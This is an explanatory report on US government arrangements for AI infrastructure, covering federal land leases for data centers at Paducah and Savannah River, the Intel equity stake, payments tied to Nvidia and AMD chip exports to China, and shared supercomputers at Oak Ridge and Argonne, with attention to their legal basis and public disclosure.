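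**Savannah River.** On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a "phased lease". The selection "does not constitute a final lease award" (NNSA, 2026), and any agreement would also need permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals.

The department was less careful at Paducah. It asked for offers on November 4, 2025, due January 30. On July 29, 2026, it announced a "landmark partnership" with Brookfield, an investment firm, NextEra Energy, a power company, and three local utilities. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes a privately funded investment of more than $100 billion. In the same release, Kentucky congressman Andy Barr thanked the energy secretary for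 "securing a long-term commitment from the federal government".

Four weeks later, Williams told Pounds that the department was still working to complete and sign leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, the former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. Unless the department and Brookfield had signed something else that isn't public, neither was yet bound to go ahead at Paducah. Either could probably have withdrawn, though with some embarrassment.

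OpenAI's lease with SB Energy at Portsmouth dates from that same month, so OpenAI may have committed to a campus before SB Energy had secured all of the federal land.

An announced partnership becomes binding when an official with the right authority signs the lease. Another company, General Matter, plans to enrich uranium at Paducah and already had a signed lease on 100 acres there by October 2025. The company would next clear trees from about 70 acres under the conditions of the lease, according to *CX-270853* (Department of Energy, 2025).

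### What the department settled before the public saw any terms

Before the department announced the Paducah partnership, it had picked the parcel, completed its environmental paperwork for the lease and chosen the developers. The companies had worked out the size of the campus and who would supply its power. Residents could have read the request for offers in November 2025, when Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 42* described the 785 acres. But they could not read the competing offers or any draft of the lease.

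There are good reasons to negotiate a lease in private. Bidders reveal their finances and costs, and a landlord who publishes its minimum price will probably get no more than that. But people outside the negotiations can comment only after the parties have made the main choices, and even then they may have to file a records request to see the terms.

Keeping the process private did not make it especially quick. Biden's timetable called for picking winners by the end of June 2025 and starting construction by January 2026. The Trump administration announced its first choices among the four sites in July 2026. Biden's dates were only targets, though, and his agencies might well have missed them too.

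### Rent and liability

The department's announcements for Paducah and Savannah River do not state the rent. Biden's fair-market requirement no longer applies, and the Hall Amendment allows a discount, so the department could charge very little. A discount would be a subsidy, but it would not appear in any appropriation.

Rent may matter less than it seems, though. At an assumed $10,000 an acre per year, 785 acres would rent for about $7.9 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of the $100 billion the developers plan to invest. The transmission lines, water system and chance of a faster start are probably worth far more to them than cheap land, but their value is much harder to estimate.

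Holland & Knight's *DOE opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers* explains that the Department of Energy also encouraged applicants in Idaho to approach its loan office, but would keep those discussions separate from its decision on the lease. A private developer could therefore build on federal land with a federal loan.

Liability covers both the new buildings and pollution from the Cold War. At Savannah River, NNSA asked for companies that would finance, own, operate and eventually decommission the data center and its power plant, which keeps most of the construction risk off the government. Cleaning up the Cold War pollution at Paducah, including a large plume of contaminated groundwater, is due to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The law on former weapons facilities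 lets the department promise to cover claims against a tenant from the department's past contamination. Such a promise could be worth a great deal to Brookfield, but the department has not said whether it will make one.

### Who will supply the power

The department says Paducah will have more generation and storage than the campus needs, and that the surplus will help lower regional energy costs. The project's published dates make this less certain. According to a fact sheet from the Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), the partners' name for the project, the data center and batteries could open as early as 2028, but the gas plant will open no earlier than 2032. The department expects construction to end in 2031.

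Because batteries store electricity but do not generate it, the data center could draw on existing power plants for about four years if it opens on the earliest date. Once running, the 2-gigawatt gas plant would exceed the campus's full demand by only 0.2 gigawatts, enough for about 150,000 homes by the industry rule of thumb that ABC News quotes.

The same fact sheet allots 600 acres to the data center, 200 to the gas plant and 300 to the batteries, a total of 1,100 acres. That is at least 315 more than the department plans to lease. The partners expect to put the power equipment "nearby" but haven't settled on exact locations.

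Kentucky's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, must approve the agreement to supply the campus with power. It is independent of the federal government and can refuse. Its review may also make some of the project's binding terms public for the first time, although utilities often ask to keep commercial details confidential.

At Savannah River, Amentum would start with gas and move to nuclear power later. NNSA's announcement gives no date for the change.

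### Objections and answers

When the department chose the four sites in 2025, it said it looked forward to working with the public and consulting states, local governments and tribes, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. Barr said state and local officials strongly supported the Paducah project. The partners set up an email address for questions and promised public meetings during development, which follows the department's choice of partners.

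The companies, rather than the department, give most of the detailed answers to local concerns. In Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the partners answer "No" when asked whether the project will affect local electricity rates. They cite a pledge by AI companies to pay for their data centers' power, and the way the local utilities set prices. The pledge is voluntary, so the utilities' rates, which the state oversees, protect customers more reliably.

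The partners expect the data center and gas plant to use less than 5 million gallons of water a day. The uranium plant was designed to use 30 million, but it closed in 2013, so most of the water use would be new demand. The partners are still studying where the gas plant's water should come from. They plan to model the noise before construction and measure it afterward.

Opposition near Oak Ridge has gone further. Anderson and Roane counties, which the city straddles, adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers in 2026, though these do not apply within the city. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group based in Knoxville, wants an 18-month national pause while governments write rules on transparency, pollution and cost. Williams did not mention any of this when he explained the department's change of plan. The only reason he gave was that the department was focusing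 its resources elsewhere, and he said Oak Ridge still had the land, water and transmission capacity for such projects.

Building data centers on federal land can be a way around local resistance. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from an association of environmental journalists, lists overcoming "growing local opposition" among the administration's aims. Counties generally cannot apply their zoning rules to the federal government's own activities, but it is less clear whether they can apply them to a private tenant on federal land. Energy Secretary Chris Wright answers critics by citing local benefits, including jobs, tax revenue and lower electricity costs. The Energy Department forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent jobs at Paducah.

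## Chip companies: grants turned into shares and payments for export licenses

The administration demanded more from chip companies than from developers on federal land, whose rents are not public and may be below the market rate. In August 2025 Intel, which designs chips and makes them in its own factories, gave the government almost a tenth of its shares in exchange for subsidies that the Biden administration had already awarded. The same month, officials said they expected 15 percent of the revenue from certain chips that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sold to China. The companies needed export licenses for those sales.

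Intel and the Commerce Department put their deal in a binding agreement, although Congress had not said that the department could take shares in return for grants. Nvidia could not point to a published rule for the 15 percent payment tied to its export licenses.

### The shares and the money

Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Commerce Department subsidizes chip factories in the United States. It signed a grant agreement with Intel in November 2024. Intel had also won money under the same act from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

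The agreement of August 22, 2025 covers $8.87 billion from these two sources. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event, gives the terms:

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares for the government | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grant | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
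| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

Intel put the stake at 9.9 percent in its press release. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion on the day of the deal, so the government got them at a discount of roughly a fifth.

Intel received all the CHIPS Act money when the deal closed on August 27. The Secure Enclave money still depends on that program's conditions, and a third party holds the matching shares in escrow until Intel receives each payment. If any shares are left when Intel's eligibility for the program ends, the government gets half of them without paying and the other half lapse. The government would therefore collect about 79 million shares even if it never paid any of the $3.175 billion.

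The government has no seat on Intel's board and must normally vote as the board recommends. It may vote as it likes on a few matters, including any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell its shares during the first year, and may now sell them only through large offerings in which banks distribute them among many investors.

### What Intel no longer has to do

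Under the 2024 agreement, Intel had to reach milestones on its factory projects before it received each payment. It had received about $2.2 billion by August 2025. When the new deal closed, the Commerce Department amended the old agreement, and Intel listed the changes in another *Form 8-K* (2025). The department removed:

- the project milestones;
- its right to part of each project's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) above a set threshold;
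- workforce requirements that went beyond the law;
- most other restrictions.

Instead of having to meet the milestones, Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. That was the maximum value of the 2024 grant, so the department could argue that it was only reimbursing money Intel had put into its factories. But the payment no longer gives Intel a reason to finish them.

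Intel still may not use the money for dividends, share buybacks, or facilities abroad, and it still faces restrictions on expanding in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities. If it breaks these rules, the department may be able to reclaim some or all of the award.

The main new incentive is a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent within five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At Intel's early November 2026 share price of about $55, the government would gain roughly $8.5 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrant therefore gives Intel a strong reason to keep the foundry business, but no reason to build a particular factory by a particular date.

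The change also weakened the subsidy, because a grant lowers the cost of a factory, while a company that sells shares gives up part of its ownership for the money. Intel warned investors that it would lose the savings in operating costs that future grants would have brought, and that other governments might want shares in return for their grants.

### The pressure on Intel's board

In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on August 11, and Intel and the government reached a deal by August 22.

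Court documents have since shown how the Commerce Department presented its terms, according to WIRED reporting summarized in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). According to Intel's notes of a call, department lawyer David Shapiro told the company's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested the administration's goodwill could be useful to Intel, for instance in its dealings with customers.

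According to the board's minutes, the directors did not find the proposed economic terms attractive. They approved the deal two days later.

These documents come from a lawsuit that Intel shareholder Richard Paisner filed in Delaware's Court of Chancery on March 5, 2026. A public version followed six days later. The defendants in Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) are Tan, Intel's other directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and the company receives any money the court awards. Paisner wants compensation for breaches of the directors' duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). He also argues that the sale was illegal and "extortionary", according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to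 US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The department had the case moved to federal court in April.

Intel's lawyers have asked the federal court to dismiss the suit. They say the board did negotiate and won better terms, such as the immediate release of the grant money. Stan reports that a judge will hear the case on December 10, 2026.

The evidence of pressure may help the directors more than it helps the department, because a board that accepts a poor offer out of reasonable fear of retaliation may be protecting the company. The same evidence would support Paisner's claim that the department demanded something it had no right to.

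### Whether the CHIPS Act allows the stake

Trump posted that the United States had paid nothing for its Intel shares, while Intel wrote in its press release that the government had agreed to "purchase" them. Each description creates a legal problem.

If the government bought the shares, the department used money that Congress had provided to encourage investment in factories. An agency may spend an appropriation only on its purpose, so the department would have to show that buying stock contributes directly to that goal. If the government paid nothing, because Intel was going to receive the grants anyway, the department required shares in return for an award it had already made, and it would need authority to do that.

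Intel's filing supports a view between the two. Intel issued the shares "as compensation" for the payments and as a condition of getting them. It had won the grant but had not yet met all the milestones, so by issuing the shares it got paid earlier and with more certainty.

The department can reasonably argue that the act allows it to take shares. The act lets the commerce secretary enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate, and it does not forbid taking shares. Keeping Intel in business also serves the aim of making advanced chips in the United States, since Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge chips there.

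On the other side, the act requires the secretary to set deadlines for starting and finishing each subsidized project, and to recover money if the company misses them. Intel's list of the surviving requirements does not mention such deadlines. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring companies to give the government shares or similar rights in return for CHIPS Act money, but the Senate did not adopt the proposal. Courts usually give failed proposals little weight, so this history is weaker evidence than the act's text.

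Intel told investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". The Commerce Department may also change the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws. So although the contract is binding, it gives Intel less certainty than a contract with a private investor would.

### The case for sharing in the gains

The administration's main defense is that taxpayers who subsidize a company should share in its success. Lutnick said in August 2025 that the Biden administration had been giving Intel money for nothing and that the government should get shares in exchange. Sanders, who opposes Trump on most things, agreed that taxpayers deserved a return.

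So far the return on the government's Intel shares looks excellent, and an ordinary grant would have produced no such gain. The government's 433.3 million shares were worth about $61 billion at Intel's record closing price on June 22, 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). By November 6 their value had fallen to about $24 billion, still 2.7 times the $8.87 billion in the agreement. These values include shares that were originally in escrow.

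However, the 2024 agreement already entitled the government to part of the cash from the subsidized projects if they did well enough, and the government gave up that right to get the shares. Shares have some advantages, because their value reflects the whole company and the government can sell them. But their value can fall by $37 billion in under five months, and it depends on many things besides whether Intel builds the factories that Congress wanted.

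The gain does not give the Commerce Department more to spend, either, because the Miscellaneous Receipts Act would normally require the department to send the proceeds of any sale to the Treasury.

Some critics accepted the idea of a stake but wanted more in return. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator called Intel "a failing company" and complained that Trump had attached no meaningful conditions to protect workers and taxpayers.

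The shareholding also gives the Commerce Department a conflict of interest, because it regulates Intel's competitors, including Nvidia and AMD, which apply to it for export licenses. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no part in the decision, and there were commercial reasons for it, including a plan to develop chips together. But outsiders can't easily tell a business decision from a favor to the regulator.

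### Fifteen percent of sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, to stay within earlier American export limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it would need a license to sell the chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

The administration changed its mind that summer. In August, Trump said he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the revenue and that they had settled on 15. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan also covered AMD.

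Nvidia's reports to investors show that little of the arrangement was in writing. In its report for the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia said that it had licenses for some Chinese customers but had not yet shipped any chips under them. Officials had "expressed an expectation" of a 15 percent share, but the government had not published a regulation requiring it. The government still had not published one by the next quarterly report, about three months later in November, and Nvidia now described the expected share less definitely, as "15% or more".

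Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia, however, warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

Without a regulation, it was not publicly known which revenue counted, which office collected the money or when payment was due. A regulation would have settled these questions and given a court something definite to review. It would normally also have given other companies a chance to comment.

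### What the share would have been worth

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, nearly all of it before the license requirement took effect. If sales had returned to that level, the government's share for one quarter would have been:

$4.6 billion × 0.15 = $690 million

Over a year, this would come to almost $2.8 billion. But Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20 chips under the licenses by late October 2025 and about $60 million by early 2026, and 15 percent of $60 million is $9 million. The licenses did not revive the market because the Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the chip. The US government does not appear to have published any record of receiving the money.

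No statute lets the Commerce Department keep a share of export revenue, so any payment would have had to go into the Treasury's general fund. The department could not have spent the $690 million on enforcing export controls or on chip factories without an appropriation. Officials also could not safely have told Nvidia to pay the money directly to a project they favored, because that would have raised the same problem as the Department of Energy's uranium sales.

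Calling the payment a gift would not solve the problem, because givers normally get nothing in return, and a company that pays to get a license is buying something.

### The bans on export taxes and license fees

The most serious objection is that the Constitution forbids taxing exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Even Congress cannot authorize such a tax. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government collect a harbor charge on exports, even though it was only 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the amount must fairly match their use of it. A charge of 15 percent of revenue is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a license application.

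The administration could answer in two ways. It could argue that nobody forced Nvidia to pay, because the company could have stopped selling the H20 in China instead. This would be more convincing if the government had been willing to grant the licenses without payment. It could also argue that the chips are not "exported from any State" in the ordinary sense, because a contractor makes them in Taiwan and they can go straight to China without entering an American state. American law still controls their sale, however. The second answer seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it in this case.

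Congress also banned charging any fee in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of an export license application, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department could argue that a share of later sales is not an application fee. But if officials would not approve the application without a promise to pay, the payment is hard to separate from their consideration of it.

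There is also a policy objection to charging for export licenses. The government restricts chip exports to protect national security, and a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to China's military. Supporters of the sales answer that the H20 was far behind Nvidia's best chips, and that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it improve. Those are reasons to grant the license, but they don't explain why the government should charge for it.

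### A tariff in place of an export payment

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China. The government's share would be 25 percent. Trump said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies.

This time the administration wrote rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a regulation allowing case-by-case review of export licenses for this class of chip. The next day, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff exempts chips for American data centers and some other uses.

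A tariff on imports can raise money from sales to China because of the route the chips must take:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the H200.
2. The license requires Nvidia to bring the chips to the United States for inspection.
3. Nvidia owes the 25 percent tariff when they enter the country.
4. The chips then leave for China.

If Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H200 chips in a quarter, as it once did with the H20, and the customs value equaled the sales price, the tariff would raise $1.15 billion.

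The tariff is much easier to check than the earlier payment arrangement. Anyone can read the rate and exemptions, the customs service collects the money under established procedures, and an importer can challenge the tariff in the Court of International Trade. The administration also no longer needs to describe the payment as a fee for a license.

A challenger could still argue that the tariff is an export tax under another name, because it exempts chips that stay in the country and applies to those passing through to China. The inspection weakens one of the administration's earlier answers, because chips that stop in the United States are then exported from an American state. The government would reply that it charges the duty on entry and that Congress has given the president wide power over imports. Courts have usually interpreted Section 232 broadly, but the law is meant to protect the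 country from harmful imports, and these chips enter only because the government requires it.

The companies best placed to bring such a case are the ones that want the licenses, and few others could show the personal harm that federal courts require.

The tariff has had little to apply to. In February 2026 the government licensed small amounts of the H200 for particular Chinese customers, but Nvidia did not know whether China would let the chips in. Nvidia still assumes no revenue from data center computing chips in China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can wait because its total quarterly revenue has grown from $44 billion to almost $116 billion since early 2025, when the H20 brought in about a tenth of the total.

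Congress has tried to influence these decisions without much success. In August 2025, a group of Senate Democrats asked Trump to reverse the H20 deal. In October, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia objected that private parties could use the act to overturn the administration's licensing decisions. Congress left the act out of the final defense bill in December.

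### Later federal stakes

According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the Intel deal was one of about 30 federal deals with companies, including Westinghouse and little-known start-ups in electron technology and rare earths. The article describes the Intel lawsuit as a welcome check that Congress has failed to provide, and criticizes the administration for stretching federal law and disclosing too little.

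Several of these companies supply the AI industry, at least indirectly. Westinghouse designs nuclear reactors, which technology companies want for their data centers. In October 2025 the government agreed to arrange financing and help with permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors. In return, once the government has committed to the reactors, it can receive 20 percent of Westinghouse's cash distributions above $17.5 billion. One of Westinghouse's two owners is Brookfield, the investment firm that the Department of Energy later chose for the Paducah campus.

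In December 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would invest up to $150 million of CHIPS Act money in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for the machines that print advanced chips. The department would receive shares from the beginning, rather than converting an earlier grant as it did with Intel. But the letter of intent behind the announcement did not bind either side.

The public could read Intel's agreement within days because securities law required Intel, as a listed company, to file the text. Private start-ups such as xLight have no such duty, so for information about the government's stakes in them, the public depends on what the department chooses to release or what someone can obtain through a records request.

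## Shared supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced new supercomputers with AMD and Nvidia, the chip companies in the China export deals. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee would get two machines with AMD chips, Lux and Discovery. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago would get two with Nvidia chips, Equinox and Solstice. The department is buying Discovery in the usual way. Under a new model for the other three, the government and the companies share the investment and the computing time.

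### How the department normally buys a supercomputer

A supercomputer for science normally begins as a project in the department's budget. The department explains why it needs the machine, invites companies to compete, and sets a baseline for the project's scope, cost and schedule. The winner contracts to deliver the machine at a fixed price. The formal buyer is usually the contractor that runs the laboratory, such as UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge, and this contractor spends federal money with the department's approval. A losing bidder therefore generally cannot protest to GAO, but the department still has several offers to compare.

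Oak Ridge bought its current flagship, Frontier, this way. The request for proposals went out in 2018, and Cray, now part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), won a contract worth about $600 million in 2019. HPE began installing the machine in 2021, and it opened fully to scientists in 2023. Frontier was the first supercomputer to pass one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second.

The government normally ends up owning such a machine, although the Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 budget request for scientific computing, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, also includes money for leased systems. The same budget pays for electricity, floor space, maintenance and staff. In fiscal 2026 Oak Ridge's computing facility received $275 million for all of this and for work on Discovery.

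Scientists apply for time on the machines, and reviewers choose among the proposals on merit. Requests always exceed the time available. In 2025, applicants to the largest program requested three times the available computing time, and applicants to a second program, for work close to the department's missions, requested five times the amount available.

### The model announced in October 2025

The U.S. Department of Energy argued that it could set up machines much faster if companies invested alongside it. Its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) described "co-investments" by both sides and shared computing power "for mutual benefit". In Reuters' *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), an unnamed official said the department would host the computers, the companies would provide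 the machines and the capital, and both would use the computing power. The official expected many more such partnerships.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Lux the first example of the new approach. In the same statement, he said the department was announcing Discovery "as part of a competitive procurement process". HPE will build Discovery with AMD processors, deliver it in 2028 and have it ready for use in 2029. Discovery has its own project and baseline in the science budget, as Frontier did.

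The department put the public and private investment in the two Oak Ridge machines at more than $1 billion but did not break the figure down. If Discovery costs as much as Frontier did, about 60 percent of that $1 billion would go to an ordinary federal purchase. It is therefore hard to tell from the total how much AMD is investing in Lux.

### Lux: half for research, half for paying users

Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips in over 500 servers, known as nodes. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, operates Lux for the department and describes AMD as "co-investing". It has also published how the two sides will share Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server running for one hour). Half go to the Genesis Mission, the department's AI research program, and half to paying users.

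AMD will use some of the paid half to develop and test its products and offer some to other companies and public bodies. Each partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. The paid half comes to 875,000 node-hours in that time, which is enough for at most five partners, and fewer after AMD takes its share.

The facility charges paying users the department's standard rate for outside users but does not give the figure. Companies that use the department's research facilities and keep their results private generally pay the full cost of their use, which would normally include electricity.

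Who paid for Lux is less clear. The official quoted by Reuters said the companies would provide it, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* refers to "DOE's investment in Lux". Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from the laboratory at a price that covers the laboratory's costs.

These accounts could describe two quite different deals:

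- AMD may have supplied most of the hardware, and its payments may cover only the cost of running its half. The government would then get half of a supercomputer in exchange for hosting it.
- The department may have bought most of the hardware, perhaps at a discount, with AMD promising to be a regular customer. The government would then carry most of the financial risk, because it would own an aging machine if AMD stopped buying time.

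The type of agreement would help settle the question, but neither the department nor the laboratory appears to have published it. A purchase would need a procurement contract. If AMD contributed the hardware to joint research, the parties could have used a CRADA or an other transaction agreement. AMD might also have a separate agreement for the computing time it buys.

Oracle's part in the project has changed without explanation. In October 2025, Oak Ridge said Lux would use Oracle's cloud technology, and Reuters listed Oracle among the companies developing the system. According to Lockwood, references to Oracle "were quietly dropped around early 2026". In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy listed AMD as its only partner on Lux. Oracle may have been supplying only software that Oak Ridge decided it didn't need. But if Oracle had promised money or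 equipment, someone else had to supply it instead, and there is no public agreement to check.

### Equinox and Solstice

The Argonne machines are larger. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). The department described "shared investments and shared computing power", but did not give a total cost or say how the money or computing time would be divided.

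The department said the announcement was in line with two executive orders, including Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits. Neither order could fund the machines. The department did not explain how it had chosen Nvidia and Oracle.

Oracle also promised the department's scientists immediate access to other computers with Nvidia chips while they waited. Neither the department nor Argonne gave a price, so it is unclear whether the department was paying for this access or getting it for free.

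Argonne announced three smaller systems, Minerva, Janus and Tara, on the same day. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* places them under an existing partnership with Nvidia, HPE and the technology supplier World Wide Technology, and says the laboratory was working with Nvidia to "acquire" Tara. Because the announcement combined systems from two partnerships, a reader could easily assume that the same terms covered all five.

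Soon after the announcement, Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located, and exactly what research it was for. Argonne National Laboratory has since answered part of this in *Next-Generation AI Systems*. Both machines will be on the laboratory's campus and serve the Genesis Mission. Equinox will go into the existing computing building, but Argonne has not named a building for Solstice.

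The government may not own Equinox, despite hosting it at Argonne. Lockwood thinks Equinox will be an Oracle "Dedicated Region", a product in which Oracle installs and runs its own cloud equipment in a customer's building. If so, Oracle would probably own Equinox, and the government would be both Oracle's landlord and its customer. The advisory committee slides list Oracle and Nvidia as partners on both Argonne machines but do not cover ownership or payment.

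Electricity could be one of the largest costs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as a 200-megawatt system. At full power all year and an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be:

200,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.07 = about $123 million

That is just over half of the $238 million that Argonne's computing facility received in fiscal 2026. The machine would not always run at full power, and Oracle or Nvidia might pay for their share. But if the laboratory paid the whole bill from its present budget, it would have to cut deeply into its other work.

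### The $1.2 billion request

The best evidence about federal spending came six months after the announcements, when the U.S. Department of Energy asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office to oversee the Genesis Mission (*Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*). According to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, the money would support the machines Lux, Equinox and Solstice.

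The sum is larger than the $1.1 billion the department requested for its entire existing scientific computing program, which includes Frontier, Argonne's flagship Aurora and hundreds of researchers. The sum also covers quantum computing, and the department did not break it down by machine.

In its overview, the department wrote that it would spend the money on the "acquisition of supercomputers" along with equipment and infrastructure, but in a later table it wrote that the money would pay for running new supercomputers and improving the laboratories' infrastructure. If the overview is right, the government would be paying for at least some of the machines that the companies were supposed to provide. If the table is right, the companies may still be paying for the hardware, but hosting it would be expensive.

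Congress had given the new office nothing for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026. Oak Ridge did much of its work on Lux in those months, so any federal money for Lux that year must have come from elsewhere in the budget. It may have come from the money the department requested for scientific computing, because the new office was using existing computing facilities to deploy and manage the Genesis Mission's machines. But the department's summary of Oak Ridge's share of that request mentions Frontier and Discovery, not Lux.

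Accounts also differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from. Zhang reports that the department wanted to repurpose money Congress had provided in 2021 for hydrogen hubs, regional projects to make and use hydrogen fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request* gives the same source and adds that the department would probably also need money from awards it had canceled. But House Science Committee staff, in *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), described the money as reallocated from the Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research. Zhang's version seems more likely because it identifies the original law and the office that held the money. It also explains why the $1.2 billion was not part of the department's headline budget total.

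Either way, the department would be moving money between accounts, which requires Congress's approval. The House did not agree at first, and its spending bill gave the new office no money while giving the Office of Science $275 million more than in 2026. The bill was only one step toward a final budget, but it shows the risk of announcing a shared machine before Congress has agreed to pay the government's share.

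The public record on the four machines is as follows:

| | Discovery | Lux | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | HPE, AMD | AMD, HPE; Oracle at first | Nvidia, Oracle | Nvidia, Oracle |
| Selection method | Competition | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Signed agreement | Procurement contract | Type not published | Type not published | Type not published |
| Owner | Government, if the purchase follows the usual pattern | Not published | Not published | Not published |
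| Who pays for the machine | Energy Department | AMD and the department, in unknown shares | Companies and the department, in unknown shares | Companies and the department, in unknown shares |
| Computing time | Scientists chosen on merit | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for paying users | Shared, in unknown proportions | Shared, in unknown proportions |
| Who pays for electricity | Oak Ridge's computing budget | Not published; users' fees may cover part | Not published | Not published |

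### Promised and actual dates

The department promised Lux for early 2026, and Reuters reported that it would come online within six months, or by late April. Lux had not yet been built when AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the fastest deployment of a computer that size she had seen.

Lux was still under construction in July 2026, according to StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. By then, AMD expected the first funded research projects to start using it in October. On November 16, Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place. Four days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live. That was almost 13 months after the announcement and nearly seven months after the date Reuters gave.

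Equinox looks further behind. In October 2025, the department said that construction would begin immediately and that it expected delivery in 2026. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave an estimate of the first half of 2026. In June 2026, Argonne's web page still described both of its new machines as "in the planning stages". By early December, neither Argonne nor the companies appeared to have announced that Equinox was running. The department never gave a date for Solstice, so there is no schedule to compare it against.

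Discovery's dates have not changed. In its latest budget request, the department plans for the project to enter its delivery phase in fiscal 2027, which is consistent with the machine arriving in 2028.

### Speed, competition and published terms

The department argues for the new model by saying it takes "months" where a normal procurement takes "years". Lux partly supports this claim. It was seven months late but still much faster than Frontier, which took about five years from the request for proposals to full use, and Discovery, which will take more than three years from its announcement.

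Part of the difference is that Lux uses chips AMD was already selling, whereas Discovery depends on processors AMD had yet to release. An ordinary competition for existing hardware might also have produced a machine in a year or two. The 13 months are counted from the announcement, and neither AMD nor the department has said when their negotiations began.

Lux is also much smaller than Frontier. It scored 221 petaflops on the Top500's test, less than a quarter of the exaflop that Frontier passed in 2022. But the test favors machines built for scientific simulation. Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, expected Lux to provide about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers.

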